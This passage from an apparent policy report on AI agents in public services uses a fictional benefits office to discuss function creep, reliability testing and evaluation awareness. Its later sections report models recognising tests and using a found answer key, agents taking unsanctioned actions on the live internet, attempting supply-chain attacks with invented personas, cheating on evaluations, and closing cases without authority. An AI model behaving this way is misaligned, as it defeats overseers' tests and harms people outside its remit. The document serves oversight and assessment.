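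Purpose limitation would not catch an agent that starts sending letters it was only supposed to draft, because the agent may be using the same data for the same purpose.

### What distinguishes creep from change

People had used the phrase "function creep" for years before anyone examined it closely. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so the definition depends on a prior view of what that is. The change must be transformative, which rules out ordinary growth, and hard to notice while it happens. People may fairly dispute it afterwards because they had no chance to debate it at the time.

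According to an earlier abstract of the article on The Living Library, a qualitative change separates function creep from innovation. The fictional agent would still be doing the same job if it handled 900 cases a day instead of 800, but its job would change if caseworkers began refusing claims based on its summaries, even if the number of cases stayed the same.

Koops also studied how people use the phrase in argument. They use it as an accusation, which is useful because it shows that an apparently steady expansion included a break that deserved debate. According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends that organisations regularly assess what a system does, discuss possible creep, and, where it has occurred, justify the change or make it more acceptable.

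Kornweitz thinks this treats creep too much as an exception. He argues that engineers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that whoever defines the "correct" purpose is exercising power. He is right about general-purpose AI, which is sold on the promise that buyers will find new uses for it. But an agency still needs a stated purpose, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that claimants and courts have something to hold it to. His point about power is more useful as advice on who should help write the statement. Claimants at the fictional office would probably have raised the danger of missed document requests before any manager did.

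### Three documented cases

Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025. CISA normally blocked the chatbot, but the agency said he had a temporary exception, according to Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version, which set off security alerts and a review by the parent department. *Politico* made this public on 27 January 2026, in an account that TechRepublic attributes to four officials.

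CISA described the permission as "short-term and limited". On 5 February, Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask what scope CISA meant by this, what the actual scope had been, and whether Gottumukkala had received any guidance. If CISA had written down an end date and the types of document he could upload, it could answer briefly. Without those details, nobody could tell whether the uploads broke the terms of the exception or the terms were loose enough to allow them.

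Sweden's signals intelligence law involved no AI, but it shows the same process over a longer period. In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi explains that in 2008 Sweden allowed its defence radio establishment to collect communications from fibre-optic cables crossing the border. After a public backlash, the government barred the police and the security service from directing the collection, though they could still receive relevant reports. In 2013, both were allowed to direct it, provided they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019, the government replaced that condition, which it considered impractical, with a rule that they could not use the intelligence within criminal investigations.

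In Sweden, the government published its proposals and the legislature debated them, so the public did not need a leak to learn about them. Naarttijärvi's doctoral research on surveillance powers more generally, based on official documents from 1945 to 2013, suggests why this openness did not stop the powers from expanding. After Sweden's first step towards preventive surveillance, each reform looked unexceptional compared with the one before. A law from the early 1970s covered foreigners with suspected terrorist links whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees rejected wider powers in the late 1980s, but the government widened them in 2007, citing the old law as a precedent.

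In the case of the United Nations World Food Programme, the new use may never have existed. The programme held biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE, which it used to estimate need and distribute food. When it announced a partnership with Palantir to streamline logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria raised concerns about their safety. According to Kornweitz, they feared the Assad government would retaliate if it believed they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

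Kornweitz regards this as function creep without a change in the software. That stretches the term too far, since on the programme's account what the system did had not changed. But the danger the workers feared did not depend on whether the suspicion was true. At the fictional office, claimants who believe the agent reports to the fraud team may stop sending documents even if it does not. An agency in a similar position could publish who has access to its data and which uses it has ruled out before it announces a partner.

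### Why uses expand

Agencies are tempted to find new uses for data they already hold. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic on how the statistical tools that assess credit risk and detect fraud can also serve counter-terrorism. These uses are statistically similar, and the data does not show how much they differ legally and morally. Linking databases makes new uses easier still, and Dekkers, in *Technology driven crimmigration*, links function creep in Dutch migration control to the growing interconnection of existing technologies.

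General-purpose AI has removed much of the remaining cost of adding a new use. This once required a budget, a supplier and specialist staff, and the people involved might have questioned the plan. Relins and Birks put the marginal cost of another application at "the cost of writing a prompt". A manager at the fictional office could quickly ask the agent for a list of suspicious claimants, without making a purchase that would trigger a review.

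Political pressure gives agencies a motive to extend a system's use. In Sweden the pressure came from terrorist attacks, while in UK public services it is largely financial. Relins and Birks cite a government review that put the unrealised savings from full digitisation at over £45 billion a year. A minister who has promised part of that sum will welcome a second use for a system that the department has already paid for. Suppliers also encourage wider use when they switch on new features by default. An agency can resist by approving a list of features and keeping everything else off until someone makes a case for it.

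Automation drift is harder to see because nobody proposes a change. The Government of Canada warns that it can occur whether or not the system's outputs are trustworthy. Good output may be more dangerous than bad, since a caseworker who has read 400 sound letters in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Over time, staff also lose practice at doing the task themselves and become slower to notice mistakes.

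The previous section left open whether a rise in rejected drafts means worse letters or more careful readers. The fictional office could find out by slipping 50 letters with known faults into the queue each month and removing them before they reach claimants. If caseworkers catch 44 in November and 29 in March, their checking has become weaker, whether or not the agent has changed. As another check, the Government of Canada suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results.

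### When a change needs a new approval

The owner can approve and record small improvements to the service without treating them as creep. For example, the fictional office might add a new type of tenancy form to the agent's list of documents or correct a confusing sentence in its letters. The office needs a new assessment for the changes of clients, service and permissions that the Government of Canada already names, and for any change that weakens a safeguard.

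Managers easily overlook weakened safeguards, because the purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi calls this a "safeguard rollback" and distinguishes it from function creep. Typically, a government accepts a power because of strict limits and later argues that the limits make the power ineffective. The benefits office would do the same if it approved the agent on condition that caseworkers checked every letter, then cut the checks to one letter in five after a backlog built up.

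The Government of Canada encourages departments to start with limited permissions and extend them as confidence grows. This is sensible, but it carries the risk that Sweden ran. Suppose the fictional office starts with 300 letters a day and raises the limit by 20% each quarter. No single increase looks important, but after four the limit is 622, and checking takes 31 hours of work a day instead of 15. The approving officer should compare each request with both the original approval and the most recent one.

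Before launch, the office can also list the extensions people are likely to want. The fraud team will want the summaries, and managers will want to skip checks when the queue grows. Writing "not for selecting fraud cases" into the statement will not stop a determined manager, but the manager will have to submit a written request for a change, which an auditor can find.

### Whether purpose still works for general-purpose AI

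Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI defeats this approach. A developer building a tool for one job, such as matching photographs of faces, has to define that job, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. An assessor can then compare error rates between ethnic groups, and one police force can learn from another's results. An agency that adopts a general-purpose model can skip this work. Its staff can describe a task in ordinary language and get a fluent answer, for which there may be no agreed standard of correctness. Without that work, an approval document can name the task but gives an assessor no evidence of how often the model gets it wrong.

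They also apply this to specialised products that use a general-purpose model for any part of their work. They would therefore count the fictional agent as general-purpose AI even if it only ever requested documents.

Relins and Birks's argument works better for some tasks than for others. The fictional office can measure how often the agent is wrong about whether a tenancy agreement is missing from a file, or whether the rules require one, because both questions have definite answers. A summary of a claimant's medical history has no single correct version to compare it with, and it can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. Relins and Birks would reply that passing a mechanical check proves less than it seems to, and they cite research in which code that had passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use. Similarly, a letter can request the right document in words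 that frighten the claimant. These problems are a reason to measure more than one thing, but the mechanical check still has value.

They are also sceptical of human review. They argue that a reviewer can find an error in an analysis only by working out the correct one, so the machine saves no work. But some work is much easier to check than to produce. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to write a letter and three to check one, 800 letters take 200 hours by hand and 40 hours with the agent. To check a summary of a 200-page file, however, the reviewer would have to read all 200 pages, which eliminates the saving. The Government of Canada similarly says that agents are usually most valuable for tasks that are "repeatable, time-consuming and verifiable".

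From this analysis, Relins and Birks conclude that an agency should prefer a narrow tool wherever it has the data, methods and expertise to build one, and should document its reasons if it chooses another kind. They accept that narrow tools can be unfair. Kornweitz describes a health algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and therefore rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. Yet this example also supports the preference for narrow tools. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues could demonstrate the bias because the algorithm gave every patient a score that they could compare with the patient's health.

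The presumption forgoes real benefits, but this objection has limited force because the presumption gives way whenever no narrow tool is viable, which its proponents expect to happen often. Relins and Birks concede that general-purpose AI could free officers from paperwork, find patterns in large bodies of evidence and flag complex concerns about vulnerable people. The Government of Canada tells its staff to avoid underuse as well as misuse. Delay also harms people. If the fictional agent would shorten each of 200,000 cases by two days, claimants would wait a total of 400,000 extra days in a year without it.

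The objection is more serious against their further proposal to pause operational use in policing until researchers have shown how the models behave in particular police tasks. Relins and Birks write that each deployment must generate its own evidence "under operational conditions", which is hard to do during a pause. An agency could gather some evidence by running a system on closed cases, where its output affects nobody, but that would reveal little about how staff come to rely on it. On timing, they make the good point that an organisation will find it difficult to withdraw once it has spent money and made public promises. A small trial with an expiry date reduces that danger if the agency is willing to end the trial on that date.

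The presumption would probably lead the fictional office to divide the work. If a simple checklist program could find the missing documents and fill in a standard letter in 70% of cases, the agent would be left with 60,000 complicated cases a year, or 240 a day. Checking 240 letters takes 12 hours, which two caseworkers can manage.

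## Testing how much the system's behaviour varies

The fictional benefits office needs to know how often its agent will get a case wrong, and whether it would reach the same result if given the same case twice. This is true whether the agent handles all 200,000 cases a year or only the complicated ones. The office cannot learn either from a supplier's demonstration, because that is a single run of a case the supplier chose.

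### Designing the test

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they see any results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They count an unacceptable process as a failure even if the outcome is correct. The fictional agent would therefore fail if it asked for the right document but opened another claimant's file while doing so. Handing a caseworker a case it finds too unclear would count as a success. Testers should still record how often this happens, because an agent that handed over every case would never fail but would save no time.

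Pan and colleagues advise testers to start with representative conditions and then probe the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. The office could draw 600 closed cases at random from the past year, so that difficult cases appear about as often as they do in practice. It could then add 60 chosen for their difficulty, with blurred scans, two addresses for one claimant, or instructions to the agent hidden in a letter. It should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined failure rate would depend on how many hard cases the testers added. Tests for unauthorised actions need a separate design.

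In some runs, testers should change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the documents, the format of a date or the wording of the agent's instructions. In others, they should make the case system slow or unavailable halfway through. The table shows a test on this scale. The agent works in a copy of the case system, so nothing reaches a claimant.

| Part of the test | Cases | Runs of each | Total runs |
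|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases drawn at random | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Repeats of 100 of those cases | 100 | 7 more | 700 |
| Same facts, irrelevant details changed | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Case system slow or unavailable | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Difficult and hostile cases | 60 | 5 | 300 |

If a caseworker needs three minutes to check each result, the 1,950 runs take 97.5 hours, or 13 working days for one person.

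The office also needs to know how well people do the same work. Two caseworkers could each decide which documents to request in 100 of the random cases, without seeing the agent's answers or each other's. If they disagree with each other on eight cases, and the agent disagrees with one of them on 11, much of the agent's apparent error comes from rules that leave room for judgement. A third person, who doesn't know which answers came from the agent, can decide which answers are wrong.

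When the supplier offers a new model version, the office should rerun the same cases and compare the results case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests to find the individual tasks on which an agent has become more or less consistent. Suppose both versions of the fictional agent succeed on all eight runs in 80 of 100 cases. The new version may have reached that standard in ten more cases but no longer meet it in ten others, and those ten others might all involve claimants with lodgers.

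The record should show the result of every run, because an average can obscure extreme cases. An agent that averages 1.2 document requests per case could still have demanded six documents from each of five claimants.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose one version of the agent always fails on the same ten of 100 test cases, while another has a 10% chance of failing on any case. If testers run each case once, both versions score about 90%. The office could find out what the first version's ten failures have in common, send such cases to caseworkers and trust the agent with the rest. With the second version, the office can't safely leave any group of cases to the agent, and two claimants in the same position may get different letters.

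Running each case several times shows the difference between the two versions. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k. For the second version and eight runs, this is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The first version succeeds on all eight runs in 90% of cases. Either version would get 20,000 of 200,000 cases wrong in a year, but the difference matters to anyone who deals with the office often. If a claimant reports eight changes of circumstances in a year, the second version would have a 43% chance of handling all of them correctly.

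*τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced this measure under the name pass^k. Testers run a case n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all cases

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds on eight of ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 for that case is 47%.

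Suppliers may quote a similar-looking figure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits programming, where an automatic check can pick out the attempt that works, but the system gets only one attempt at each claimant's case.

### Measurements of agents in 2025 and 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. One has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other has 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded each instruction five ways, and gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing.

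They found that accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability had improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible in general research. Agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse when an instruction was reworded, which is a problem for an office whose claimants all describe their circumstances differently. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

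Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on each task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that demanded a tenancy agreement from every homeowner would score 1 for consistency. An assessor should therefore never accept a consistency score without an accuracy figure. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives both, though its consistency score also covers the agent's steps and use of resources. The model had an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

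A model's "temperature" setting controls the element of chance in its choice of words. Results still varied when Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed it, although some suppliers will say that this removes the variation. They attribute the remaining variation to technical causes such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the server. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did not offer the setting.

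Variable behaviour would be easier to manage if an agent could flag its own doubtful cases. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated and still not help caseworkers choose which letters to read closely, for example if it reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures improved in customer service but stagnated or worsened in general research.

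The study has limits that matter to an agency. Its customer-service results rest on 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. It used one agent design per benchmark and a language model to judge violations. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so an assessor who quotes a figure should check which version it came from. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, the same agent's scores can vary substantially between benchmarks. The fictional office therefore can't rely on the study's figures for its own system, though it can use the same method.

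Two other studies measured how quickly success falls with repetition. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used 33 types of office task, each in ten variations with different records and values. Agents built on four different models and using ready-made tools completed between 11.8% and 18.5% of individual tasks. None completed all ten variations of any type, although each completed at least one variation in a third or more of the types. Agents that typed commands into a terminal did better, so these figures partly reflect the weak design of the tool-based agents.

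*IDA-Bench* (2025) tested data analysis and found that the model DeepSeek-V3 reached the required standard on 25% of tasks in one attempt, but on only 5% in all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.25³, or 1.6%. The actual figure was higher because some tasks were easy enough for the model to get right repeatedly, so an assessor should measure repeated success directly rather than calculate it from the average.

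How consistent an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Caseworkers check the fictional agent's letters, but nobody checks its document requests, so the requests need to meet a stricter standard.

### What a clean test proves

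Suppose the 600 random cases produce no serious faults. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 2%, a clean test of 600 would happen only about five times in a million. With a lower rate, luck becomes a better explanation. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which luck would produce a clean test exactly 5% of the time:

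(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had performed more than 30 operations without a disaster. The table applies the exact formula to the fictional office.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Cases a year out of 200,000 |
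|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,900 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 100 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. The true number of faults might be zero, but the office could also have seen 600 clean runs if the agent were going to fail 900 claimants a year. A single failure in the 600 would raise the bound to about 0.8%, or 1,600 cases. Fixing that fault and rerunning only the failed case would not justify reporting a clean test, because the repaired agent is a different system that the office has tested only once.

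The 700 repeats don't count towards the 600, because they test whether the agent is consistent, not whether it can handle the workload. If the office had run 60 cases ten times each, it would also have 600 runs, but they would cover the circumstances of only 60 claimants. A random sample of 60 has about a 9% chance of missing a kind of case that makes up 4% of the workload and always goes wrong. A random sample of 600 would almost certainly include it.

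The office would need about 60,000 runs without a failure to show that the agent fails fewer than ten claimants a year. If each run took three minutes to check, a caseworker would need 3,000 hours, or 400 working days, to check them all. The office could instead run the agent on incoming cases without using its output, while staff handle those cases as usual. At 800 cases a day, this would take 75 working days, provided that software could do most of the checking. The supplier might well replace the model before then, and the office would have to start the count again.

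For some failures, there is better evidence than repeated test runs. The office can confirm that the agent cannot close cases by checking its account settings, which is much quicker than 60,000 runs. Human review also reduces the harm, although less than managers tend to assume. If caseworkers catch 44 of every 50 faulty letters, 120 of every 1,000 faulty drafts would still be sent. This assumes that the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the ones the office planted to test its staff.

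### When the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check shows that this assumption can fail badly even when an agency is careful. The city built the system to decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts, ran bias tests and sought the views of people the system would affect.

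Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first tested its model on past applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Most of that difference disappeared after the city adjusted the weights in the training data.

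From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate barely changed. The city shelved the pilot that November.

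The training data is part of the explanation. More than half of the applications in it were labelled worth investigating, while the city's own staff flagged only about 7% of the people who received welfare. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains the excess investigations, which the city could have corrected by raising the score needed for a flag. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The model also completely replaced the staff's initial screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. It could have compared them throughout if it had kept a random tenth of applications for staff alone to screen.

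Smart Check was an older kind of scoring tool. Running each application through it eight times would not have revealed any of this, because the surprise came from the change in conditions.

New York City's chatbot for businesses is a looser example. Rabanser and colleagues list it among systems that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use, because it gave illegal business advice. They argue that asking it the same question repeatedly would have shown that different users got different answers, and that checking its confidence would have shown it was overconfident. This is plausible, but they are judging in hindsight, and their experiments did not include the chatbot.

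The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but in software they often share a cause. If the agent misreads a new tenancy form, it will misread every copy, and a failure rate of 0.5% over the year could mean 1,000 wrong letters in the week when landlords start using the form. Pan and colleagues found such clustering in records of self-driving test cars. The monthly count of times Waymo's cars left autonomous mode varied about twice as much as it would if the events were independent. Once they allowed for this, an apparent improvement over two years was no longer distinguishable from chance. A test with no failures cannot reveal clustering.

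Automated checking is also less reliable when the checker and the system it checks fail for the same reasons. Suppose the office uses a second copy of the model to review the first one's letters, and each copy misses 5% of faults. Together they would miss only 0.25%, but only if their misses were independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

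Any change to the system makes the reliability evidence out of date. Pan and colleagues say that this evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, and that developers should retest the affected parts after a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. The office might rerun 50 cases after correcting a sentence in a standard letter, but it should repeat the whole test after switching to a new model.

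### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in March 2026. While answering questions from a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from their unusually specific form that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

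The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of recognition led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, but that the effects on behaviour were again only modest so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of models that anyone can download.

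*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Alignment here means whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend.

An agency can search the agent's logs for remarks about testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions a test during evaluations and in real use. A large difference suggests that the test looks artificial. The report adds that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't noticed a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

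Most of this research concerns harmful requests and rule-breaking, which are not much like routine casework. An agent that misreads a tenancy agreement will probably misread it in a test as well, but one that skips steps when the queue is long might not do so when the queue looks like a test. An agent's ability to recognise tests therefore casts more doubt on evidence that it follows its instructions than on evidence that it reads documents accurately.

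The fictional office could check this by placing copies of 50 closed cases in the live queue, with a caseworker ready to intercept anything the agent produces, and running the same 50 in the test system. A privacy officer needs to approve the reuse of the files. Suppose the agent requests an average of 1.1 documents per case in the test system and 1.6 in the live queue. Because the cases are the same, their mix cannot explain the difference. The difference could still be due to chance, so the office should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions. It should also look for differences between the two systems. Matching figures would not be conclusive either, because the agent may have noticed the old dates in the copied cases.

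### When testing cannot settle the question

The approving officer should set the tolerable failure rate before the test. Suppose the officer can accept 1,000 clumsy letters a year but no more than ten document requests that wrongly lead to a suspended payment. Six hundred test runs without a failure would then be enough for the letters, but the suspensions would need about a hundred times as many. The assessment should report both conclusions, because a single entry such as "testing complete, no issues found" would hide the fact that the suspensions need more testing.

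For the fictional office, the finding might read:

The office tested the agent on 600 closed cases in November 2026, using the model version in the approved-use statement, and found no serious faults. If live cases resemble these and faults occur independently, the office can be 95% confident that the rate of serious faults is no higher than 0.5%, or 1,000 cases a year. The test does not show that the rate is lower than that. The office also ran 100 cases eight times each, and in 88 of them the agent requested the same documents every time. It has not tested the agent during a surge in claims, or on documents written by claimants' AI tools. It could not establish whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The office has no sound basis for estimating the chance of a fault that affects thousands of cases at once, so it gives no figure.

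The test doesn't support replacing the last sentence with "unlikely", though an assessor under pressure may want to do so because the form probably has a box for it. If the form requires an entry, the assessor can write "unknown" and attach the finding.

The officer can then ask for more evidence, refuse the system, or approve a use small enough for the existing evidence to support. After the same 600 clean runs, there could still be as many as 100 serious faults a year at 20,000 cases a year, instead of 1,000. That is still ten times the officer's limit for wrongful suspensions, so the office would also have to stop the older payment software from automatically suspending anyone over a request the agent made.

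## Estimating whether the system will act beyond its authority

The fictional benefits office's 600 clean runs put an upper limit on how often its agent makes serious mistakes on ordinary cases. They are much weaker evidence about overreach, because an agent that can finish a case by the approved route has little reason to try another. To estimate how often the agent will do something nobody authorised, the office has to look at cases where the approved route is blocked.

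### How overreach arises

Suppose a claimant's file lacks a tenancy agreement. The office has instructed the agent to request one, but hasn't specified what to do if the claimant has already replied that she has no written agreement. The agent can't mark the file as complete in the case system without the document, but it can still close cases because a technician copied its permissions from a caseworker's account. It is also instructed to clear its queue by the end of the day. It could do so by closing the case as withdrawn, but the claimant would then get no money.

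The agent closed the case without authority only because its instruction was incomplete, it met an obstacle, it had a tool available and its goal rewarded finishing. If the instruction had covered claimants without written agreements, the agent would have passed the file to a caseworker. If it had lacked permission to close cases, its attempt would have failed. Without pressure to clear the queue, it might have left the file open and reported that it was stuck.

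The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar combination when some of its own test agents acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* lists a very hard task, open internet access, no specific rule for using it, and an agent that kept searching for a way to complete the task.

### Error, manipulation and choice

A log entry can show that the agent closed a case, but not why. The agent may have misunderstood its situation, followed someone else's hidden instructions, or exceeded a limit it had enough information to recognise.

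The people who set up the system can cause errors. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular, a security company, in which models had to break into a fictional target and were told they had no internet access. Irregular had connected them to the internet by mistake, and the target's name happened to match a real website's address. One model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Anthropic reports four incidents with the same kind of cause. It used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for others and found none as severe. The fictional office could cause a similar error by connecting its test agent to the live case system.

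Manipulation requires someone who wants to cause harm. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider has no authority to request this. At the fictional office, a request like this might be hidden in a letter that a claimant uploads.

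People can also use AI as a weapon, which is a different problem from AI exceeding its authority. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suffered a cyber attack in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the Prime Minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but that investigators had not finished their work or named the attackers. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says that regular payments continued and that there was no evidence of customer data loss. Whoever used those tools presumably intended the attack, so the incident is not evidence of how often an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

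The word "choice" describes only what the agent did with the information it had. The best evidence of a choice is a log in which the agent has a request refused, or mentions the rule in its reasoning, and then finds a way round. Even a full log may be inconclusive. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An assessor who cannot tell a choice from an error should record the cause as undetermined, because the two need different remedies. Better information may prevent an error, but an agent that already knew the rule needs a technical barrier.

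### AISI's runs of July 2026

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. The agents had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden item. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking.

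In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

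The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs combined. By the method used for the office's own test, their failure rate could still be as high as 6.6%. That method assumes the runs are independent, but these were not, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence.

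AISI made the task harder than it intended because, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. But an ordinary office is most likely to repeat this part of the incident. Sooner or later, the benefits office will give its agent a case that no permitted action can complete, without anyone noticing.

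### The September simulation

AISI then built a simulation, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), to test whether newer models would do the same. A second AI model simulated the websites and software that the tested model appeared to be using, so no real system was at risk. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those that long-running agents rely on when they run out of room for the full record. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident.

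According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside its scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. AISI then tightened the wording to limit the exercise to named local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack on a simulated internet target in some runs.

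GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before acting, while the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. Requesting permission therefore makes an agent safer only if a person answers. The office needs to know what the fictional agent does if it emails a caseworker to ask whether it may close a dormant case and the mail system replies that the request "has been received and will be processed".

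AISI regards the model's awareness that it was in a simulation as the main limitation of these results. The scenarios were also based on a known incident, so they are good at finding that kind of failure but a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary work.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later study of more models, found that most of them took some unsanctioned actions in simulated challenges, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. When models stopped short of an attack, some said it would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical barriers, though the reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret. The difference matters to an agency, since an agent that stops only because it lacks an account may carry on once somebody gives it one.

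### One model, four rates

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overreach varies widely across several tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI earlier found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a figure from OpenAI's own testing.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
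|---|---|---|
| AISI, July runs with internet access | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% (1 of 35 runs) |
| AISI, September simulation | Completed attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% |
| AISI, July review of cheating | Attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

OpenAI's test gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 0%, so it ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or bypass controls in workplace settings. Both organisations could be right, since a model may stay within the boundary of a named target and still exceed its authority when it gets stuck on a long task. An agency that asks a supplier for "the overreach rate" should also ask what the supplier counted,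 what the agent was trying to do, and which safeguards were on.

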